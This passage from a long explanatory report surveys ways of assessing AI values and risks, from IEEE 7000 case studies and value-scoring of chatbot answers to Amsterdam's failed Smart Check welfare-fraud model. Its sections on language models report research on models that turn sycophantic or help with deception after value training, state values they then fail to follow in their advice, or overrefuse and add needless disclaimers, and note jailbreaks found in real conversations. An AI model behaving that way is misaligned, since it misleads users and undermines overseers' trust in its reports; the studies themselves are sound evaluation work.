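The telemedicine start-up provides a small test of this kind. The analysis had warned that the company's ranking of doctors could cause distrust, and that the service would fail without the profession's support. According to the 2020 paper, the chief executive heard this a year into the project and did not want to believe it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then dropped the ranking. The warning seems to have been right, although this is a single case and the method's inventors reported it. The case also shows that a correct warning achieves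 little when the person who receives it is free to ignore it.

### Familiar values and a forgotten environment

Bednar and Spiekermann were more critical of the students' ideas in a companion paper on the same exercise, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022). Here they looked at all 1,264 ideas about values that the ethical questions produced, including repeats.

The students often named values that were already prominent in public debate, so a team that works without a list of values may still rely on a familiar set. In answer to the utilitarian question, at least a third of the students mentioned health, privacy and profit or productivity for every product. The duty question is meant to make people reflect on their deepest principles, but more than half of the students answered it by mentioning privacy.

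About half of the ideas concerned the well-being of individuals, and only 10.5% concerned social values such as community. The only environmental value was a greener city, thanks to couriers on bicycles. No one mentioned the electronic waste from discarded smart toys or the emissions from running AI. Bednar and Spiekermann call this attention to the environment meagre, and suggest that traditional ethical theories may pay too little attention to nature.

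Virtue ethics did the most to move students beyond familiar topics. They identified 44 of their 47 virtues with it, and it led them to ask whether patients would become impatient if a doctor was always available online.

Bednar and Spiekermann compared the students' ideas with 11 themes that other researchers had found in 84 sets of AI guidelines. The students covered nearly all of them and added many more, but missed the environment for telemedicine and transparency for the teddy bear. Checking against a list would have revealed both gaps, which weakens the case against ready-made lists. The sensible order is therefore to ask the open questions first and check the answers against a list afterwards. IEEE 7000 allows for this, since its ranking criteria include protecting the environment and considering existing guidelines. But a team that uses the ranking only to order the values it has already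 found may miss the chance to add others.

### A career-advice chatbot

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard's vocabulary to an AI system already in use, whereas the students had worked with plans. The system was a career-advice chatbot based on ChatGPT, which a European public employment service had launched in early 2024. The public soon complained of false information and gender bias.

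The researchers, who included Spiekermann, had records of 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. Many users were only playing with the chatbot, for instance by asking how to make lasagne. After filtering, the team focused on 187 conversations in which people had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, a pregnancy or money trouble. These contained 593 chatbot answers. The team derived nine core values from a sample of conversations, then looked for answers that fell short of them and noted how each might affect the user.

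Motnikar and colleagues found 32 kinds of failure. Failures of attentiveness, such as forgetting what the user had said, affected 25.8% of the answers. Failures of clarity were the rarest, at 6.1%. The chatbot suggested teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach, and a career in nutrition to someone who was overweight. False information was less common, but the researchers considered it potentially severe, because people could base important decisions on it.

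These percentages show a developer how often each problem occurs, which the student experiment could not do. However, they apply only to the sensitive conversations and to GPT-3.5, a model long out of date. The researchers also judged the effects on users from the text, without asking the users. Because the chatbot was already in service, they used only part of the method, omitting the stakeholder meetings and the ranking.

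Motnikar and colleagues divide gender bias into several problems that a developer can fix separately, such as assuming that a user interested in nursing is a woman, or switching between forms of address. This is more useful than an instruction to "remove bias". But fairness is not among their nine values, and reading conversations one at a time cannot show whether women generally receive different career suggestions from men with the same interests. Finding out would require comparing groups, and the service had not collected the users' gender.

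Company reports provide less evidence. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops for a business system with an AI assistant at a large education provider. The firm reports that the workshops exposed risks early and won the trust of the staff's works council, but it gives no measurements. Werner (2025), in *Researchers Present Value-Based Engineering Solution to EU AI Act Compliance Challenges*, describes a proposal to use the method to comply with the EU AI Act but reports no results.

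### Is value engineering the answer to autonomy?

Noriega and Casanovas, in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, propose a division of labour between conventional risk management and work on values. They distinguish three kinds of AI risk, each with its own strategy:

- **Inertial risk** grows with long-term trends, such as more computing power and investment. The strategy is to keep watch.
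- **Disruptive risk** comes from sudden changes, such as the rapid spread of ChatGPT. The strategy is to react, for instance by borrowing safeguards from medicine or finance.
- **Fundamental risk** comes from AI systems themselves, because they can make decisions without direct human intervention. The strategy is prevention.

They consider value engineering suitable for fundamental risk. By value engineering they mean designing an AI system so that its behaviour demonstrably respects an explicit set of values, a narrower aim than that of IEEE 7000. They argue that if a system can act without asking anyone, something has to govern its choices from within. Harms correspond to values, so a system that reliably respects a value also avoids the corresponding harm. The argument holds only if someone can objectively assess whether the system satisfies the value.

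The three categories come from an analogy with share prices, which forecasters divide into a trend, the effects of outside events, and a residual. The analogy gives little support to the claim about autonomy. A residual is whatever the trend and events don't explain, and share prices reflect investors' expected earnings, not harm to people. The better argument is that AI, unlike most other technology, can act independently.

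The condition is easy to meet in some cases. An engineer can test whether an automated car stops for a school bus, or whether a chatbot gives the right opening hours. The condition is much harder to meet for tact or sensitivity. Motnikar's coders first noted 1,034 problems in the chatbot's answers and kept 585 after discussing them. In their 2020 paper, Spiekermann and Winkler concede that one user may appreciate the privacy a system offers while another doesn't notice it. They suggest collecting users' experiences and treating the register as proof that the engineers tried to do right, though a register can't prove that the users are better off.

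A system's degree of autonomy is also a poor guide to where thinking about values is useful. The feared rivalry between doctors would have come from a ranking that the doctors supplied, and the system would have decided very little on its own.

A system's autonomy matters less than whether people can agree in advance on what would violate a value and then check for it. If they can, engineers can write a requirement with a threshold and test the system against it, however autonomous it is. If they can't, as with a child's courage or the trust between doctors, the three questions can still raise the concern, but somebody has to ask the people affected after the launch.

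## Rating language models against basic human values

A team that follows IEEE 7000 finds the relevant values by asking the people a system affects. That is hard for a chatbot that millions of people use for thousands of purposes, so some researchers take an existing list of values from psychology and rate the chatbot's answers against it. They most often use the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

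Such ratings describe patterns in what a model writes. They don't show that the model cares about anything.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz identified ten values that people in all cultures recognise, although people differ in how they rank them. The values fall into four groups, which Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, summarise roughly as follows:

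| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (independence), stimulation (excitement and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (not harming others or breaking norms), tradition (cultural and religious customs) |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and nature) |

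Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, someone who leaves an office job to sail round the world pursues both stimulation and self-direction. Values on opposite sides conflict because pursuing one usually means giving up some of the other. The sailor gives up security, and seeking power over people gets in the way of universalism.

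A chatbot's answer therefore can't score well on every value. *PICACO* (2025), a study of steering models towards several values at once, calls it implausible that one response could embody all ten. A developer who uses the theory has to choose a profile, which sets how much each value should count.

### How Value FULCRA scores an answer

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, turned Schwartz's theory into a scoring method. They took 2,500 questions that could provoke harmful answers, each with two answers from language models. The theory breaks its ten values into 58 specific items. An answer gets +1 on an item it clearly supports, −1 on an item it opposes and 0 if there is no obvious connection. They then converted the item scores into scores for the ten values, so each answer becomes a list of ten numbers.

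GPT-4 did most of the labelling, using five differently worded instructions for every answer. The majority label was final unless the five versions disagreed too much, in which case three people with master's degrees in psychology decided. In a check on 200 answers, agreement between the versions was about 0.65 for the items and 0.72 for the ten values. This was similar to or better than agreement between the human labellers.

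One question was how much hitmen cost. A model whose answer said that hiring one is illegal, and suggested help for anyone in danger, got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A model whose answer gave a price range got +1 for achievement, but −1 for conformity and security.

The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the labels. Each evaluator takes the definition of one value, the question and the answer, and outputs −1, 0 or +1. Running it once for each of the ten values gives the full profile. The best evaluator, built on Llama 2 7B, was right 83.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 94.4% for stimulation but only 63.0% for benevolence. Few answers had anything to do with stimulation, so an evaluator that always output 0 would usually have been right for that value.

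Most safe answers supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, while unsafe answers usually opposed them. The evaluator was least accurate on four values, including three of these. Even so, when Yao and colleagues applied it to five models that are now long out of date, the results broadly agreed with ordinary safety scores, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the top and Vicuna-13B at the bottom.

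### An invented answer scored on three values

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to get rid of an employee who is often absent because her child is ill. The developer wants answers that help the user without hurting anyone else, so the target is +1 on achievement, benevolence and conformity. Three possible answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Achievement | Benevolence | Conformity | Distance from target |
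|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give her late shifts until she resigns | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.8 |
| A refusal to help | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| A plan for flexible hours | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from the target. For the first answer, it is √(0² + 2² + 2²), or about 2.8. Yao and colleagues propose training models to reduce this distance. In this example, that would favour the plan for flexible hours over the refusal, and the refusal over the late shifts. This order is sensible, and the three scores explain it better than the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would.

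However, an answer that helped the manager poison the employee would also score +1, −1 and −1. The labels record whether an answer goes against a value but not how much harm could follow. They don't give a probability either, because they describe an answer that the model has already produced. Value FULCRA also has no score at which a developer should hold a model back.

### Harms outside the usual categories

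Developers usually test models for categories of harm such as hate speech or breaches of privacy. Yao and colleagues argue that these categories cover only known problems, while even a new kind of harm goes against something people value. For example, the test collections they reviewed did not list manipulation in the workplace, but their scoring method can still describe it by the values it opposes.

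The argument is plausible for recognising a harmful answer that a model has already given. It is weaker for finding one, because someone still has to think of the question that provokes it. Yao and colleagues sampled their own questions from a collection organised by risk category, and they already knew that their example was harmful. A stronger test would check whether the evaluator flags a problem before any person has noticed it.

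The ratings may also fail to reflect factual mistakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine in a caring tone, the answer could well get +1 for benevolence.

### Do value profiles predict harmful answers?

Choi and colleagues trained 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, each towards a different profile of Schwartz's values. Fourteen profiles gave weight to only one value or one group of values. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

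The first test used 3,000 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. The models completed each opening ten times. The value-trained models produced at least one toxic completion for 30.9% of the openings, compared with 17.0% for the original model and 5% to 6% for versions trained to follow instructions. The training material can't easily explain this, since only five of its more than 8,000 examples scored above 50% for toxicity. But the 30.9% is an average over all 154 profiles, so it doesn't show which values are dangerous.

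Choi and colleagues compared the profiles with the models' responses to harmful instructions in 25 categories. Some of the links match human psychology, such as the one between hedonism and sexual content. Surprisingly, models trained towards universalism were more likely to help with deception, and those trained towards power were less likely to help with physical violence, although people who value power are more prone to violence. The researchers suggest that the universalist models may have helped because the deception appeared to serve a greater good, and that the training arguments about power often included the claim that violence must be prevented. They thought of both explanations after seeing the results. With ten values and 25 categories, there are also 250 possible links, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

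Their last experiment is more informative because it changed something. The researchers told the value-trained models to disregard the suspect value and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful):

| Type of harm (suspect value) | No added instruction | Told to disregard the value | Told to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.10 | 2.45 | 2.87 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.43 | 2.69 | 2.91 |
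| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.50 | 2.65 | 2.87 |

Naming the value to suppress worked better than a general request to be safe for models that researchers had deliberately given a strong value profile. With three newer models that had no value training (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B), naming the value lowered the scores by only 0.07 to 0.52 points, and the general request worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Without an added instruction, the original Llama 2 scored slightly worse than the value-trained versions on all three types of harm. These results did not show the extra danger that Choi and colleagues found in toxic completions.

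Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used values that are easier to recognise in a chatbot's answers. They trained and prompted eight openly available models towards 15 values, one at a time, and then gave them 500 harmful requests. Models refused more often when steered towards honesty, empathy or legality and less often when steered towards deception, violence or creativity, with creativity reducing refusals more than violence did.

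That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had about 31,000 training examples for creativity and only 637 for violence. In a separate test, the models steered towards violence expressed it in only about 3% of their answers. The result is still a reason not to assume that a pleasant-sounding value is harmless. All 15 values also made the models more validating and sycophantic, so a developer who trains for empathy to get more refusals may create a different hazard.

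*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) infers a model's priorities from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas that each set some of 16 values against one another. These priorities predicted risky choices in the dilemmas and risky behaviour in HarmBench, a separate test. Care, which sounds innocuous, was among the values that helped predict the HarmBench behaviour.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that changing a model's value profile can change how it responds to harmful requests. They give weaker support for the idea that an assessor can judge how dangerous a model is from its profile, because a value sometimes has the opposite effect from the one its name suggests.

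### Values in real conversations

Test questions designed to provoke harm reveal little about how models behave in ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. From a sample of 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and named the values the answers expressed, without a fixed list to choose from.

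It found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Many others, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice, depended on the subject. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the user wanted harmful or unethical content.

The rarest values are the most useful for risk assessment. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the sample. They led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic's safety teams investigated further. Unlike Value FULCRA, this method shows how often a model gives a worrying kind of answer in practice. But it doesn't show what the users did next, and it works only after release, when people have already been exposed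 to the hazard.

The measured accuracy of the labels also depends on who checks them. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers found them accurate 98.8% of the time. Arora and colleagues used the same instructions with a smaller model, then showed people an answer with four possible values. At least one of three people picked the expected value in about 77% of cases overall, but in only 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues think people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic, so they notice empathy only when there is a lot of it.

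In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* extended the work to 309,815 newer conversations, divided equally between three models and 20 languages. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May. The researchers condensed the thousands of values into four scales, such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth, but both differences were small, at less than a quarter of the standard deviation between conversations.

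Claude's responses also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore come away with different ideas of how good it is. A test made of harmful requests would miss this possible unfairness. Anthropic has not yet studied how the differences affect users or whether they occur alongside problem behaviour, so it is unknown whether they harm anyone. The four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses.

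### Questionnaires and behaviour

It takes much less effort to give a model the questionnaire that psychologists give to people. Choi and colleagues did this to check that their training had worked, but recent studies suggest that the answers predict a model's behaviour poorly.

Earlier mismatches between models' answers and their behaviour might have arisen because the questionnaires were written for humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 statements about habits that models have, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered them 30 times, and Contreras compared the answers with 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, rated by 151 people. The average correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the 95% confidence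 interval of −0.07 to 0.18 includes zero. The models described their own wordiness somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.40.

These are habits, not moral values, but the results for other traits are similar. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models' descriptions of their own personality in most cases matched their behaviour about as often as expected by chance. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing results from questionnaires, including Schwartz's own, with the answers that models were likely to generate. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports are still useful under some conditions, so an assessor would have to show that those conditions hold.

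Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness to users correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only at 0.18 with ratings by people. Automatic scores can therefore match a model's self-description without reflecting how people see its answers. This problem could affect Value FULCRA, which relied on GPT-4 for most of its labels, and Anthropic's assessment of Claude, which used Claude itself.

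The same model can also score differently from one test to the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), based on 150,000 queries to models, found that answers swing when researchers repeat a question. It treats a model's values as a distribution instead of a fixed point, although the answers of advanced models still cluster around an idealised core. An average over many runs and wordings is therefore more trustworthy than a single score. But averaging won't help if a model's behaviour consistently differs from the values it states. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes models that state desirable values and then fail to follow them in the advice they give. It warns that automated value audits could create a false sense of safety if they replace human oversight.

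### Does a human theory fit language models?

Schwartz built his theory on surveys of people, and some of his survey items make little sense for a chatbot. Arora and colleagues give the example "I enjoy the pleasures of life". Huang and colleagues doubt that a hedonism score is meaningful for a model.

Part of Schwartz's circle of values seems to hold for language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five values designed for models: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Models that scored high on risk-taking also tended to score high on self-direction (a correlation of 0.60) and low on security (−0.78) and conformity (−0.72). Schwartz describes the same opposition in people. Rationality had no strong counterpart among his ten values. The five values also predicted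 a model's safety better than Schwartz's did.

*Value Portrait* (2025) keeps Schwartz's values but replaces his questions with material from real conversations between users and models. People rated how closely each item resembled their own thinking, and the researchers recorded how those ratings correlated with the people's values. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored high, while power, achievement and tradition scored low. *Value Portrait* attributes this pattern to safety training and notes that most of the models had similar profiles. If so, a good profile doesn't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one with similar training.

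Lists of values made for language models should describe them better than lists of human values do, but they can be less useful for assessing risks to people. The most common values in Claude's conversations were helpfulness and professionalism, which describe a good assistant. A list drawn only from the values models express may leave out other things that matter to a person whom the assistant misleads or treats unfairly.

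## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a human rights assessment followed by a failed pilot

A public body can assess an algorithm by starting from fundamental rights instead of drawing up its own list of values. Dutch public bodies have a questionnaire for examining how an algorithm affects those rights. Amsterdam completed it for Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and then tested the model on real applicants.

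Amsterdam had the national childcare benefits scandal in mind. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed the benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from MIT Technology Review. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) blames the scandal partly on a discriminatory algorithm and considers it almost impossible to develop such systems free of bias.

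### The questions in IAMA

The questionnaire is called IAMA, from the Dutch for "impact assessment for human rights and algorithms". Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version, which public bodies can also use for the rights assessment that EU law requires for some high-risk systems.

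A team of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, works through the questions in about five hours of meetings. They discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and method it uses, and what staff will do with its output. Then they turn to rights:

1. The team brainstorms which rights the algorithm could harm or protect, and keeps those it will realistically affect.
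2. The lawyer checks whether specific laws or court judgments already settle whether the interference is acceptable. If they do, the team can go straight to the final weighing of interests.
3. Otherwise, the team rates the interference as light, medium or serious.
4. It asks how likely the algorithm is to achieve its aim, and whether that justifies an interference this serious.
5. It asks whether another measure would achieve the aim with less interference, whether changes to the algorithm would help, and what residual risk would remain.

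A serious interference is acceptable only if the algorithm is very effective and nothing milder would work. If the team can't justify the algorithm at step 4 or 5, the team has to rethink the design.

The rating in step 3 combines the importance of what is at stake with how far the algorithm restricts it:

| | Limited restriction | Far-reaching restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Less important aspect of a right | Light | Often medium |
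| Aspect close to the core of a right | Often medium | Serious |

If staff can easily correct the algorithm's output, for instance, the restriction is probably limited. The table resembles a risk matrix, but neither axis is likelihood. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, a summary from IAMA's makers, includes the question of how likely an infringement is. The 2026 questionnaire has no scale for likelihood, which matters mainly in step 1, when the team decides which effects are realistic. At that point, one team might drop an unlikely but grave interference that another might keep and rate as serious.

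At the end, the team weighs all the interests and writes its advice. An official or politician then decides whether to go ahead and accept the residual risk. Gerards and colleagues concede that the team's weighing can never be entirely rational, because interests such as privacy and cost savings are hard to compare.

Amsterdam did its assessment years before this revision. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) is an English edition of the original version, which also covered the algorithm's purpose, data, use and effect on rights. It suggests asking a panel of citizens about the purpose, but lets the organisation decide whether to do so.

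*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of IAMA at 15 Dutch government organisations. According to PrivacyWeb, participants liked discussing the algorithm with people from other fields but sometimes found the process slow and some questions less relevant. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) reports that the makers have since simplified it. Participants' opinions are weak evidence that IAMA prevents rights violations, because testing that requires observing what happens once an algorithm is in use.

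### A model meant to reduce investigations

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payment. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

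In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision about which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. According to one internal projection, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

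Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that a welfare model in Rotterdam used 315, including age, gender and language skills. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

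The city also chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that essentially adds up a separate contribution from each piece of data about an applicant, so staff can see what raised the score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register of government algorithms, describes the human checks that followed. One employee decided whether the flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

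### The objection from welfare recipients

The city carried out a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, an IAMA and a quick scan of information security. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. According to the register, the assessments showed how far the city could reduce the risks and what the residual risks were, but the entry doesn't list those risks.

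The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings failed to persuade the members. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

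The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, but continued with the project. The council's main objection in its letter was to building the model at all, but the developers had treated the letter as advice on how to build it. Lowering the error rate couldn't resolve that objection, because even a model that made no mistakes would have profiled every applicant to find a few cases of fraud.

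The council's argument about proportionality is open to doubt. The 3% covers only fraud, while Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. Caseworkers already read every application, so the model added automated profiling to a check that people faced anyway. IAMA does cover this dispute, with questions about whether the aim justifies the interference and whether something milder would work, but the assessment left the answers to the organisation that wanted the model.

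Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but that doesn't answer the council's question of whether the city needed the model. The elected city council could have debated that question, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work.

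### Early bias and its correction

The city also had to decide what would count as unfair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, compares four measures. For the first version of the model, they gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
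| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, out of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

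A model can't usually be fair by all four measures. The figures in the table imply that, in the caseworkers' opinion, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. Suppose the city had achieved its aim and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants in each group. Those people would all come from the 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. An innocent Dutch applicant would then have a 10/53, or 19%, chance of being flagged, and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 10/40, or 25%, chance. The city could defend its choice of measure, but it was a value judgment that couldn't be derived from the data.

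In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

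*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), published that same month, notes that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither but was still biased. Its data points could be related to nationality, and it was trained on caseworkers' past decisions, including any mistakes they made more often with some groups.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is rare. Their bias was the opposite of the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

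To correct it, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people who hadn't, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and error in the training data.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same chance of being wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction did not help men, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether applicants with children fared worse, and Lighthouse Reports discovered this later.

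Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness to groups such as migrant women. Testing for fairness to such groups would mean splitting the applicants into ever smaller groups, until each was too small to reveal a bias.

### What happened in the pilot

The public register dates the pilot from April to July 2023. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction:

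| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers | First model | Corrected model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. According to Lighthouse Reports, its flags were barely more likely to be right than the caseworkers' flags.

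The city's evaluation was more favourable. The summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The sources differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes them doing so, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

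Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the training data were split evenly and 7% is the true rate among real applicants, a score at the threshold of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data, or about 1.27 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives about 0.1 to 1 among real applicants, so an applicant just above the threshold would have only about a 9% chance of needing investigation.

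Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily removed the bias. The amount of bias is also unclear. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. The result for women and men may therefore be "inconclusive", but that is not a reason to think that the model was fair.

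The sources also give different dates for the end of the project. The register gives September 2023, shortly after the pilot, which is probably when the city stopped using the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project, and the council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the shelving to autumn 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake for 2023, because the article places the shelving nearly a year after the reporting began, and the reporters sent their first request to the city in January 2023.

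### Could the assessments have predicted this?

The assessments didn't predict that the bias would reverse, and it is hard to see how a questionnaire could have. The register entry, written before the results were in, listed more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations as advantages of the new method. Those expectations came from tests on older applications.

IAMA can still help identify the weak point, because the 2026 version includes a question about whether the training data are representative of the people on whom the organisation will use the algorithm. Smart Check's data clearly were not, since they came from people whom caseworkers already suspected. An honest answer would have given the city reason to expect problems, but only measurements on new applicants could show that the people harmed would be women and Dutch citizens.

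The city could have made those measurements with less risk to applicants. In its first test, staff checked the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. The city could have tested the corrected model on new applications in the same way before acting on its flags. In July 2026, Digital Government announced a national technical agreement on checking profiling algorithms for bias, which gives Dutch organisations more guidance on such tests.

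### How officials and critics explain the failure

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Groot Wassink thought it would be very difficult to justify an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased. Bodaar later said that the city had perhaps been unwise to start with such a complicated system and would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

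Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it was also a decision to go back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans.

De Zwart acknowledged that the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI, but thought it had applied that advice to "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was necessary. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

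Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the Participation Council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of recipients instead. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She also asked what else the money could have paid for. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

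Berkers is right that ending the project left a biased process in place, but that is a reason to measure and correct the caseworkers' bias rather than keep a model that may have been no better. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. If Smart Check had worked perfectly, de Zwart's argument about bias would have been weaker, but the city would still have had to justify profiling people who depend on it for an income.

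### What rating wrongful investigations would have added

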